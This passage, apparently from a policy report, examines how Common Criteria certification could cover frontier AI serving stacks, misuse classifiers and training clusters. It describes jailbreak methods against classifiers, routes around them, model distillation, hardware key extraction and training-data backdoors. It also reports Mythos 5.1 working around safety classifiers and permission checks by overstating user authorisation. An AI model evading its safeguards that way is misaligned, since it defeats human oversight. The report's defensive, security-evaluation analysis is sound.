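A boundary around the serving stack includes the software that loads the weights, controls who may use the model and returns its answers. This covers much of what has to be assumed when only the weights are certified. The weights become the asset that this software protects. The developer still has to decide how much of the underlying system to include, because the software runs on servers and accelerators (the specialised chips that do a model's arithmetic) that often belong to another company.

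### One request, from gateway to reply

Designs differ between developers, but a request to a hosted model usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | User's text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives the request over an encrypted connection and decrypts it | Readable from here on | Not present |
| Authentication | Checks the customer's key or login, permissions and usage limits | Readable if the same program holds the request | Not present |
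| Scheduler | Chooses a server and groups requests from several customers | Readable | Not present |
| Inference engine | Splits the text into tokens and directs the calculation | Readable as tokens | Decrypted when the engine loads them |
| Accelerator memory | Holds the numbers while the chip works on them | Readable as tokens and intermediate results | Readable while the model runs |
| Response | Turns the output back into text and encrypts it for the journey | Readable until the gateway encrypts it | Not present |

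The developer can encrypt the traffic between its machines, but each machine has to decrypt the text to work on it. Logs may keep another copy. Many developers place misuse classifiers before or after the engine, and these need to read the text too.

The weights are exposed for much longer than any one request. The engine decrypts them at startup, and they stay in memory until somebody shuts the model down, which may be weeks later. A popular model also runs on many servers, so a thief has many copies to choose from.

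### Software alone, or software with hardware

The developer could draw the boundary around the gateway, the authentication service, the scheduler and the inference engine, and assume that the cloud platform underneath is trustworthy. This is the easier evaluation, because the developer wrote or chose all of this software and can give the laboratory the design documents. But the assumption is a large one, covering the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides a physical server into virtual ones), the accelerators, the building and the cloud provider's staff. The evaluation would again exclude the false technician who copied weights from a server's memory.

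The alternative is to include the servers and accelerators. The certificate could then cover the place where the weights are most exposed. But the developer would need design evidence from the chip makers and the cloud provider, which could stall the evaluation. Google designs its own accelerators and runs its own cloud, so it could try this more easily than a developer that rents its servers. Separate certificates for the hardware could supply some of the evidence, if the scheme accepts them.

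American practice favours the software-only boundary. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, has a *Protection Profile for Application Software* that covers ordinary applications, including those running in a cloud container. Under this profile, the product "is not accountable for security functionality" in platform layers hidden from it. A developer might be able to certify its serving software against the profile, but under exact conformance it could not add its own requirement about protecting the weights.

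### Adapting Common Criteria to the cloud

Common Criteria developed around products that customers install and keep at a known version. A group of certification bodies, laboratories and vendors has been working out how to apply it to services. Common Criteria Portal's *CC in the Cloud* lists the group as a technical community that has the support of the standard's development board but does not meet the criteria for an international technical community.

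The CC in the Cloud Technical Work Group's *CC in the Cloud Essential Security Requirements* (2022), an early draft, describes several difficulties with evaluating products that run in the cloud. A traditional evaluation records the exact version of the product and of every layer beneath it, but a cloud provider may replace hardware, firmware or operating systems without the product detecting the change. Customers share machines with other customers and have to trust the provider's staff far more than they would if they ran the product themselves. A buyer may also be unable to rent the platform on which the laboratory tested the product.

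The group proposes relying on a "trusted platform". For software delivered as a service, the application is the TOE, and the operating system, hosting and hardware belong to the platform beneath it. The vendor can leave the platform and its administrators to the cloud provider, but should cite evidence that somebody has assessed them. This evidence might include existing Common Criteria certificates, validated cryptography, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for security management, or an authorisation from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

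The draft is stricter about secrets. It does not accept encryption at rest as sufficient protection for keys, and it says evaluators should consider how the vendor creates, delivers, revokes and destroys them. For a hosted model, these keys would include the one that decrypts the weights.

The CC in the Cloud Technical Community released its first public guidance in February 2024. A revision followed a year later, after comments from the German scheme, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* (2025). Canada, the United States and Australia have issued statements supporting the work.

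### Policy Letter 32 and the first American evaluation

NIAP's Policy Letter 32, dated 1 February 2025, opened the US scheme to software delivered as a service. It applies to services that conform to a protection profile suitable for the cloud, as Corsec's *Common Criteria Evaluations for Cloud-Based SaaS Products* explains, and no such profile exists for a frontier model. Applus+ Laboratories describe the main conditions:

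- The cloud environment in which the TOE operates must have FedRAMP authorisation.
- If the service relies on its platform for a security function, that platform must be on NIAP's list of evaluated products.
- Both ends of a connection must prove their identity wherever the profile offers this as an option.
- The vendor must list every third-party component by name, version and build number.

The platform rule could be the hardest for a model developer to meet. Applus+ points out that few operating systems are on NIAP's list, that an operating system may be outdated by the time it is listed, and that the rule may be unworkable for services built specifically for the cloud. A serving stack also relies on accelerators and their drivers. Vendors can ask NIAP's director for exceptions, which NIAP decides case by case.

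The policy followed a pilot evaluation of Intune, a Microsoft cloud service that organisations use to manage their employees' phones. In its security target, Microsoft (2024) put the service and its Android app inside the boundary. Microsoft left out its Azure cloud, the Azure vault that stores cryptographic keys, and the directory service that authenticates administrators and users. The protection profile allowed this because it assumes a trustworthy platform that provides services such as logging on. If a model developer copied this boundary, the key that decrypts the weights and the system that checks who is asking for it would both be outside the boundary.

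Microsoft also treated the evaluated configuration as a snapshot of the software and operating system at the time of testing. The profile permits snapshots for vendors with "little to no control" over the cloud beneath them, a description that fits Microsoft poorly because it owns Azure. Microsoft continuously updates a single version of Intune, and customers cannot postpone server updates. It issued several releases during nearly two years of testing. The certificate names one of them and does not cover later ones.

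NIAP's *Validation Report for Microsoft Intune* (2024) shows how testing changes when the vendor runs the product on its own machines. The laboratory could not run every test independently, so it ran some at Microsoft's offices and others over video calls, and it received some evidence by email. Microsoft itself stated that Intune had no high-risk vulnerabilities in the government cloud. NIAP recommended penetration testing for cloud weaknesses that the profile did not address, and for this evaluation it relied on FedRAMP and on Defense Department teams that simulate attacks. For a hosted model, the cloud weaknesses outside the profile would include some of the most direct routes to the weights.

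Much of the assurance therefore depends on FedRAMP's approval, which has not always been a demanding test. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that the programme authorised one of Microsoft's biggest cloud offerings even though the company could not fully explain how it protected data moving between servers. Government reviewers had complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". FedRAMP authorisation is better support for an assumption than none, but a buyer should still ask what the assessors managed to examine.

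### What FedRAMP covers for a hosted assistant

FedRAMP has dropped the term "authorization boundary" for the services it approves. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* explains that using the term for both a cloud service and an agency's own system caused confusion, because the agency's boundary always includes resources beyond the service. In May 2025, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) replaced the old boundary guidance for 20x, its faster approval route. *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), by the assessor Aprio, notes that one rulebook now governs both 20x and the older route.

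The scope of a FedRAMP authorisation depends on federal customers' data. A provider has to include whatever is likely to handle that data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This includes most of the serving stack, since the user's text passes through nearly all of it. The weights are in scope as part of a system that processes agencies' data, but the theft of a copy might not expose any government documents. An authorisation could therefore satisfy an agency's concern about its own files without establishing whether a foreign state could steal the model.

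OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes versions of the two products approved at the Moderate level through FedRAMP 20x. This version of ChatGPT supports only chat mode, so the approved service is narrower than the commercial one. The public pages do not show where the boundary runs, but agencies can review the assessment scope and the division of responsibilities in OpenAI's Trust Portal.

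The model can change while the approved service stays the same. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its FedRAMP environment and in August 2026 added the GPT-5.6 models through its already authorised ChatGPT Enterprise offering. The authorisation appears to attach to the service rather than to a particular set of weights, whereas a Common Criteria certificate names an exact version. Kelley also noted that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. A scope built around customers' data does not directly address that concern, which falls under T8, the model's own actions.

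Other AI companies are following. In November 2026, Perplexity became the first company to complete the full 20x process at Class C, roughly the old Moderate level, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing offers a way to assume less about the cloud platform. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine and blocks other software on the server from reading it, including the cloud provider's hypervisor. The developer then has to make sure that it sends the key for the weights only to a machine with this protection. It does so by remote attestation:

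1. When the protected machine starts, the processor records hashes of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the hashes with a key that belongs to that chip and that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected memory.

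Accelerators also need protection, since they hold the weights most of the time. NVIDIA's H100, for example, produces its own attestation report and encrypts traffic between itself and the CPU. It does not encrypt its memory, which is harder to tap because it is inside the same package as the chip.

A developer that uses all this no longer has to assume that the cloud provider's administrators are honest or that the hypervisor is sound, but it does have to assume that the chips work as described and that nobody has extracted their signing keys. Attestation could also tie the certificate to the running service, because the hashes show whether the evaluated version is the one that started.

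Recent research has weakened the assumption that keys stay secret. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between the processor and its memory on current Intel and AMD servers. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys and forged attestation reports. They could also make work on an NVIDIA accelerator appear protected when it was not. *Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, described a different attack on an older type of memory, using a device costing about $50.

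Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the threat model for these products. They respond differently to software attacks. When researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed in January 2026 that a malicious host could interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines, AMD had patches available.

The chip makers' position is reasonable if a cloud provider guards its buildings well. But if the security target also assumes a secure server room, nobody has evaluated the physical attack. A forged report creates a further problem, because the attacker can tamper with their own machine. If the key server accepts any genuine chip, it might send the key for the weights to a server in the attacker's building, however secure the developer's server room is. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from chips it knows to be in its own or its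 provider's data centres. Evaluators could test that rule if the key server were inside the boundary.

### Copying a model by using it

A customer can copy the model through its API (T3) even if the serving stack meets every requirement about access and encryption. This copying, called distillation, needs only ordinary answers. The gateway authenticates each request, the engine answers it correctly, and the weights never leave the server. The copy imitates only some of the original's abilities, but that may be enough for the customer.

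In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. These are one company's allegations about its competitors, but they illustrate why a limit on each account is a weak defence. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed. In the same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning.

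Protection against extraction, which targets the weights themselves, is easier to turn into a requirement than protection against distillation. An attack that recovered one component of several OpenAI models relied on detailed information about the probabilities behind each answer. A developer could require its API to withhold that information, and a laboratory could check that it does. For distillation, the developer could claim that the service limits usage, checks customers' identities and detects certain patterns across accounts. Evaluators could test those functions with simulated customers. A claim that nobody can distil the model would fail, because any useful answers it gives customers can also be used to train another model.

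### When the weights are right and the answers are wrong

Serving software can also change a model's behavior even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic described a case in its September 2025 account of three bugs that had worsened Claude's answers over the preceding weeks.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests in early August. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug was a faulty setting on servers using Google's accelerators, which occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. In the third, a change to the code that selects the next token exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program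 that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the accelerator. This fault sometimes made the system exclude the most probable token.

A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not clearly reveal the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed faults.

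A serving-stack certificate could require the developer to run a fixed set of prompts on a carefully checked reference system and show that the live service gives matching output, within a stated tolerance. The evaluated configuration would have to specify the compiler, the settings and each type of accelerator, since Anthropic served Claude on hardware from three suppliers and the bugs did not affect them all equally. The software-only boundary is also a problem here, because a developer could argue that the compiler belongs to the platform, and evaluators would then have to trust the component that caused the third bug without checking it.

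### How this boundary treats the eight threats

How several threats are treated depends on whether the hardware is inside the boundary. In the right-hand column, the servers use confidential computing and the key server is also inside the boundary.

| Threat | Software only | Software with hardware |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Theft by an outsider | Claimed for attacks through the service; attacks on the platform or building assumed away | Claimed more widely, though physical attacks may remain an assumption |
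| T2: Theft by an insider | Mostly assumed away | Claimed in part, against the cloud provider's administrators |
| T3: Copying through the API | Claimed in part, as limits and detection | The same |
| T4: Tampering before release | Claimed in part, if the engine checks signatures when it loads the weights | The same |
| T5: Dangerous help | Left out unless the model's refusals or the classifiers are inside | The same |
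| T6: Takeover of the servers | Claimed for the serving software; platform assumed | Claimed |
| T7: Bypassing the classifiers | Claimed in part: evaluators can check the routes through the stack | The same |
| T8: Unauthorised actions by the model | Claimed in part, where the stack restricts the model's tools and network access | The same |

For T7, evaluators can test whether every interface of the evaluated service sends its traffic to the classifiers. They would not find a separate test server that gives employees direct access to the same model, because that server is outside the boundary.

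The claims about theft have the same limit. Of the five environments RAND considered, this boundary covers the public service, and possibly installations elsewhere if they run the evaluated configuration. Every claim in the serving stack's certificate could still be true if a thief took a copy the developer keeps for training, research or internal use.

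## Certifying the misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers look like a more natural TOE than the weights file or the serving stack. A classifier has one security purpose, takes in text and returns a verdict, and a laboratory can attack it without understanding the much larger model it guards. Anthropic has already given the American and British governments' AI institutes several versions of its classifiers to test before it released the models those classifiers protected.

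Classifiers also address dangerous help (T5) more directly than any other part of the system. The refusals trained into the weights are a weaker barrier. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), widely known jailbreaks could bypass the refusals of most models then available. The difficulty with this boundary is that a classifier can only judge what other software sends it.

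### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is acceptable, uses a language model to generate examples from the rules, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The original system had an input classifier, which read the user's request, and an output classifier, which read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway. Anthropic reported that together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the system required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

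*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways to get past this design. An attacker could get a harmful question past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or code words that the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the request. Such attacks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but scored 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another.

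Their newest version considers the request and the answer together, and works in stages:

1. While the model is answering, a small program called a probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The probe converts a weighted sum of these into a score for how harmful the exchange looks, averaged over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a small language model trained for this task.
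3. The system combines the two results: *final score* = 0.55 × *probe score* + 0.45 × *classifier score*.
4. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

The probe adds almost no compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Over a month of live traffic, it passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack each version, and counted a weakness as high-risk if testers could use it to get answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

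| Version | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the top row | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

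The newest version clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If it were only as robust as the version in the top row, 198,000 attempts would have found about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. The results also depend on who is attacking. Testers in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that made the version with two classifiers fully answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

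Anthropic has since used the same design against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which Trajectory Labs staff spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from that model alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, and in ten of them they had split the task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows. The classifiers could therefore classify every request correctly while a user pieced together part of an attack from the answers.

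### Why the classifier cannot prevent its own bypass

From EAL2 upwards, the standard includes a security architecture requirement. The developer must design the product so that nobody can bypass its security functions or tamper with them, and must explain how the design achieves this. Evaluators then check the explanation.

A classifier alone cannot meet the requirement that it not be bypassed. A program in the serving stack passes each request to the classifier and uses the verdict to decide whether to release the answer. If that program skips a request, the classifier never checks it. Protection against tampering is easier to design because the developer can sign the classifier's files and restrict who changes its thresholds, but these measures still rely on the machine the classifier runs on.

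The developer would therefore have to assume that the serving software sends every request and answer to the classifier and applies its verdict, and that the service stops answering if the classifier breaks down. Anthropic said in 2025 that if its output classifiers went down and the model kept answering harmful questions, it would regard that as somewhat worse than a period when universal jailbreaks were available. It expected such events to be rare.

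Protection profiles for firewalls have long relied on a similar assumption, that all traffic between two networks goes through the firewall. A firewall's owner can check the cables, but customers of a hosted model can't see how the developer routes requests.

The newer design also makes the TOE boundary much harder to draw than it would be for a classifier that reads only text. The probe reads the guarded model's internal activations, so the evaluators would have to either trust the activations that the inference engine supplies or include the model and the engine in the TOE.

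On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 hands flagged cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a claim that blocked users get no dangerous help depends partly on what Opus 4.8 can do.

### Routes around the classifiers

The routing assumption has to hold wherever the model runs, including on systems the developer doesn't operate. Developers' own documents describe several routes on which it could fail (T7).

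Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as partner cloud platforms where customers can use the model. AWS offers it through both Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy states that a partner's environment "may have a different set of safeguards" and requires the company to document how its models meet the policy there. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic kept that documentation confidential. Testing the classifiers alone would not show whether they work well on every platform.

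Fine-tuning services let customers train a model further on their own data. Anthropic says access such as fine-tuning may make safeguards harder to enforce, and that it will review its safeguards before offering a significantly new form of access like this. The training can also change the model's activations, so a probe built for the original model may be less accurate on a customer's version.

Some customers are allowed to avoid the classifiers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can access Mythos directly. Mythos also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product available to every Claude Enterprise customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release, with expanded vetting programmes for life sciences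 and cybersecurity. OpenAI also offers selected life-science institutions a less restricted version of its services.

These exemptions serve biologists and security researchers, who need answers that the classifiers would block. But anyone who steals an exempted customer's API key gets the same access. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it vets these customers and monitors their use, and it pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys on black markets.

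Developers' staff also use models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic turned them off to measure what Mythos 5.1 could do in cyberattacks, and its training process includes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. During internal use, monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 itself working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic put these and similar cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even so, a security target that treats users as the only attackers would not cover these cases.

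Finally, someone who steals the weights can run them without the classifiers. Anthropic considered both a thief who uses the model privately and one who makes an unguarded version widely available. It relies on weight security to prevent either, and that security is entirely outside a classifier-only boundary.

### Testing something nobody can list

Even without these routes, the developer would struggle to write a requirement for the classifier. Patel argues that modern evaluations depend on claims that testers can list. If a vendor says a product supports twelve encryption settings, the evaluator tries each one and records the result. A learned component's behaviour has no such list, and people discover its failures rather than reading them in a specification. Patel concludes that it is unclear what to require of a classifier or how a laboratory should test that requirement.

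Anthropic has published something close to a specification for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. It sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk work with legitimate uses, such as penetration testing, which they should block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, much of which they block as a safety margin.
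- Benign work, such as fixing known flaws, which they should allow.

Evaluators could sample requests from every category, but users can word a request for ransomware in endless ways, and Anthropic says the classifiers' behaviour may change.

A requirement that the classifiers never miss a prohibited request would be hopeless, as it would for trained refusals, even though attacks on classifiers take more effort. The one high-risk weakness in the newest version took 30 hours to find. An evaluator might give that attack 1 point for time and 6 for expertise, with none for inside knowledge, access or equipment. The total of 7 falls in the Basic range, so the product would fail at every grade. If the developer banned suspicious accounts quickly, the evaluator might add 4 points for a moderate window of opportunity, which would raise the rating to Enhanced-Basic. But the systems that ban accounts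 are outside this boundary.

A workable requirement would have to set maximum error rates on fixed lists of requests, like the refusal rate suggested for the weights, and limit how many harmless requests the classifier may block. The rates would hold only for those lists, one version of the classifier and one model that it guards.

Anthropic's 2025 tests show how much a classifier's block rate depends on the list of test prompts. The classifiers it was preparing to release blocked 99.7% of exchanges that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, and 98.3% of attacks that had got detailed answers in an earlier bounty programme. They blocked only 72.3% on a virology test and 64.6% on a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The two lower rates are less alarming than they look because those tests leave out the most dangerous questions. Still, a developer that chose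 its own list could claim almost any of these rates.

The classifier also changes quickly. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that two months later the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Error rates measured at the June launch would have been out of date by August.

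Fast updates are part of the defence. In one 2025 experiment, Anthropic built a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in another hour or two. Training on variations of earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Common Criteria evaluations often take months, so a developer with a certified classifier might have to choose between leaving a known jailbreak unfixed and running an uncertified version. Patel describes the same dilemma for ordinary security patches.

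How much the guarded model matters depends on the classifier's design. Cunningham and colleagues did not think it made much difference to their comparison of classifiers that read only text. It matters more for a probe, because the developer trains the probe on one model's activations, and a result for that model is weak evidence about the next.

### Which threats a classifier certificate would cover

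| Threat | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Theft by an outsider | Assumed away | Stolen weights run without the classifiers |
| T2: Theft by an insider | Assumed away | The same |
| T3: Copying through the API | Left out | Copying needs only harmless requests |
| T4: Tampering before release | Mostly left out | The developer could claim only that nobody has altered the classifier |
| T5: Dangerous help | Claimed in part | Evaluators can measure error rates on fixed lists |
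| T6: Takeover of the servers | Assumed away | The attacker could skip the classifier or ignore its verdict |
| T7: Bypassing the classifiers | Assumed away | Other software routes the traffic |
| T8: Unauthorised actions by the model | Assumed away or left out | The model is part of the environment |

T8 changes awkwardly because the model is now in the operational environment. The developer could assume that the model never tries to get around its safeguards, but evaluators would have good reason to question that assumption, given the cases Anthropic found in its own monitoring.

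### When the small claim is worth having

This boundary would work best for a classifier sold as a separate product. A company might run an open-weight model on its own servers, for its own staff, and buy a classifier to put in front of it. The company controls the routing, so it can check the assumption that the evaluators left untested. It would also get error rates measured by an independent laboratory instead of relying on the seller's figures.

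A hosted model also needs its routing evaluated. Common Criteria has methods for evaluating products composed of separately evaluated parts, and for reusing earlier results. A developer could have its classifier and the serving stack that calls it certified separately, then have evaluators examine how the two work together. The evaluation boundary would then include routes to the model through the public service, but not those through staff tools or stolen weights.

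Independent testing of the exact version in use would be valuable in either case. When Anthropic presented its largest set of red-team results in 2025, it warned that they came from earlier classifiers. The deployed versions were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, and the company could not guarantee that they were equally robust. A certificate would at least tie the test results to a named version, and a buyer could ask whether the developer still used that version.

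How useful the measured error rates are also depends on which attacker the buyer is worried about. They are useful to a buyer who wants to know how easily an ordinary user could get help with a weapon. They are much less useful to a government worried about a hostile state, which might bypass the classifiers by stealing the weights or an exempted customer's key.

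## Certifying the training cluster

The boundaries so far all begin with a finished model. A signature on the weights cannot show that somebody poisoned the training data, and a serving stack protects only the copies of the weights that it runs. To close these gaps, an evaluation has to cover the training cluster, where the developer makes the weights. The developer can present the cluster either as the place where it makes the product or as the TOE itself.

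### How evaluators examine a development site

Common Criteria normally covers the security of a development site under its assurance requirements, not its functional ones. Evaluators look at the site because an attacker could interfere with development to plant a flaw in the product, or obtain the design and find existing flaws more easily. ISO kept these life-cycle requirements in the 2026 edition.

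One part of certification is configuration management, the system a developer uses to track every component and control who may change it. Under Common Criteria's methodology, evaluators check that each item has a unique identifier and that only authorised people can alter it. At the highest level, the system must automatically record who made each change and when. Evaluators usually sample these records, because their aim is to check whether the system works, not to find every small error. Higher levels also require developers to track more items, starting with the product itself and adding its source code, reported flaws and development tools.

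Development security covers buildings, machines and people. The developer documents its locks, access rights, visitor rules and staff checks, and evaluators judge whether these protect the design and implementation well enough. Evaluators can also visit the site to watch the measures in use and interview staff.

Delivery requirements protect the product on its way to the customer, for example with checksums or signatures. A hosted model is never delivered to the customer, so the transfer of its weights from the cluster to the serving machines would probably have to count as a move between the developer's own sites, which comes under development security.

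A low-level evaluation leaves out much of this because the standard assurance levels include development security only from EAL3 upward. Without a protection profile, other countries recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, so a foreign buyer might get no recognised assurance about the cluster.

### Certifying a site once

Some products pass through a dozen sites around the world, and visiting all of them for every evaluation would be slow and expensive. Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007), guidance edited by Germany's information security office, describes how to certify a site without reference to any particular product:

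1. The developer defines the site, which may be one building, part of a building or several locations.
2. It writes a site security target listing the threats. The guidance gives the examples of a malicious employee altering source code and a cleaner stealing it.
3. Evaluators examine the site against life-cycle requirements, which must include configuration management and development security. The developer may not add functional requirements.
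4. When the developer later has a product evaluated, it cites the site's certificate. The product's evaluators check that the sites fit together and that each claims to resist attackers at least as strong as those the product must resist.

In Europe, reuse depends mainly on audit reports. *Star Methodology* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out a report that lets different laboratories and certification bodies use one site's results for several products. The EU scheme's rules do not define site certification, but the main national bodies will keep accepting one another's reports, according to *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* by TrustCB, a certification body that sells site certification. TrustCB includes data centres among the sites it can certify if they are involved in making chips, operating systems or application software intended for evaluation.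 A training cluster might qualify if the scheme accepted the model as application software.

The most detailed rules are for smartcards and similar devices. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) assumes an attacker of high potential and covers topics from locks to staff departures. A developer may replace or omit a measure only if it can justify doing so. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the requirements.

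### Where the smartcard comparison breaks down

A smartcard's development site matters mainly because the work done there affects the card. Some sites also hold valuable secrets, such as the cryptographic keys put into finished devices, so evaluators have experience with protecting more than a design. But a training cluster holds the whole product in usable form. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so a thief could take a nearly finished model months before the developer had a product to certify, and some of the models on the cluster never become products.

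The Common Criteria development-security requirement fits a training cluster poorly. It asks for the confidentiality and integrity "necessary to ensure that secure operation of the TOE is not compromised". This is a strong requirement for a smartcard, because a leaked design can help an attacker break cards already in use. But a hosted model keeps working if somebody copies its weights, so an evaluator could reasonably conclude that the requirement demands little secrecy for them. The developer can prevent this reading by stating in the security target that nobody may copy the weights from the development environment, but it is not required to.

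Checking production is harder too. At the highest level of configuration management, evaluators confirm that the developer's procedures produce the product they tested. They can recompile a small program themselves, or watch a factory make a smartcard and compare it with their samples. No laboratory could repeat a training run that occupied thousands of accelerators for months, so the evaluators would have to rely on documents. The 2026 edition has a component called "Regenerate TOE with well-defined development tools", which a frontier developer would find very expensive to satisfy.

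It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. The standard's term is "implementation representation", meaning the form from which the developer creates the product without further design. By that definition, the training data and code resemble source code, and the weights resemble the compiled program. But a developer could argue that the weights are the implementation representation, which might keep the training data off the list of tracked items. For a claim about tampering (T4), the evaluators should insist that the list include the training data.

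### Development environment or TOE?

Suppose a developer certifies its serving stack, with the weights inside the boundary and the cluster as the development environment. The certificate could support a limited claim about T4, that evaluators examined who could change the data, code and weights and found the controls adequate. It could support a similar claim about procedures against theft by outsiders (T1) or insiders (T2) if the security target required secrecy. However, the evaluators might never try to steal anything. The methodology mentions attempts to break into development machines and extract information only as one way to justify the developer's measures at the higher of two levels.

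The assurance would apply only to the model named in the certificate. If the same cluster held the weights of an unreleased model, or of a version trained without safeguards, those weights would not be part of the TOE. A site certificate could cover them better, because it does not depend on a particular product and the developer could obtain it before training starts.

Now suppose the cluster is the TOE. The weights become an asset that it has to protect, and the developer can write functional requirements such as these:

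- The storage system encrypts every checkpoint and releases the key only to approved machines.
- Two people must approve any export of weights.
- A gateway limits how much data can leave the cluster.
- The cluster runs training code only after a second person has approved it.

Evaluators would test these functions and look for ways around them. For T1, the certificate could support the claim that an attacker of a stated strength cannot copy the weights through the cluster's interfaces. For T2, the claim could be that no employee acting alone can export the weights, and for T4, that nobody can change the training code without approval.

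The two designs could lead to different verdicts on the same cluster. If any researcher can download a checkpoint, an evaluator might give this attack 3 points for expertise and 3 for restricted knowledge of the cluster, with none for time, opportunity or equipment. The total of 6 is Basic, so a cluster-TOE that claimed to counter T2 would fail at every grade. If the cluster were only a development environment, the evaluators might accept the same arrangement because the developer vets its researchers.

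Making the cluster the TOE could leave the building's guards and doors unexamined, even though it seems the more ambitious design. The developer can then assume that the building is secure, whereas if the cluster is a development site, the evaluators have to examine its physical security and would normally visit.

A cluster would also be difficult to keep certified as a TOE, because a certificate covers one configuration, while researchers constantly change training code and operators replace failed machines. Size alone does not rule a cluster out, since the standard allows a complete local network to be a TOE. The developer could include in the TOE only the parts that change slowly, such as the checkpoint storage, the key server and the gateway, and use a site certificate for the building and procedures. This seems more practical than certifying every machine, although somebody would still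 have to check that the two certificates fit together.

### Poison that survives training

T4 is the best reason to look at the cluster, because damage done during training can be invisible afterwards. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in documents designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed an attacker needed to control a percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

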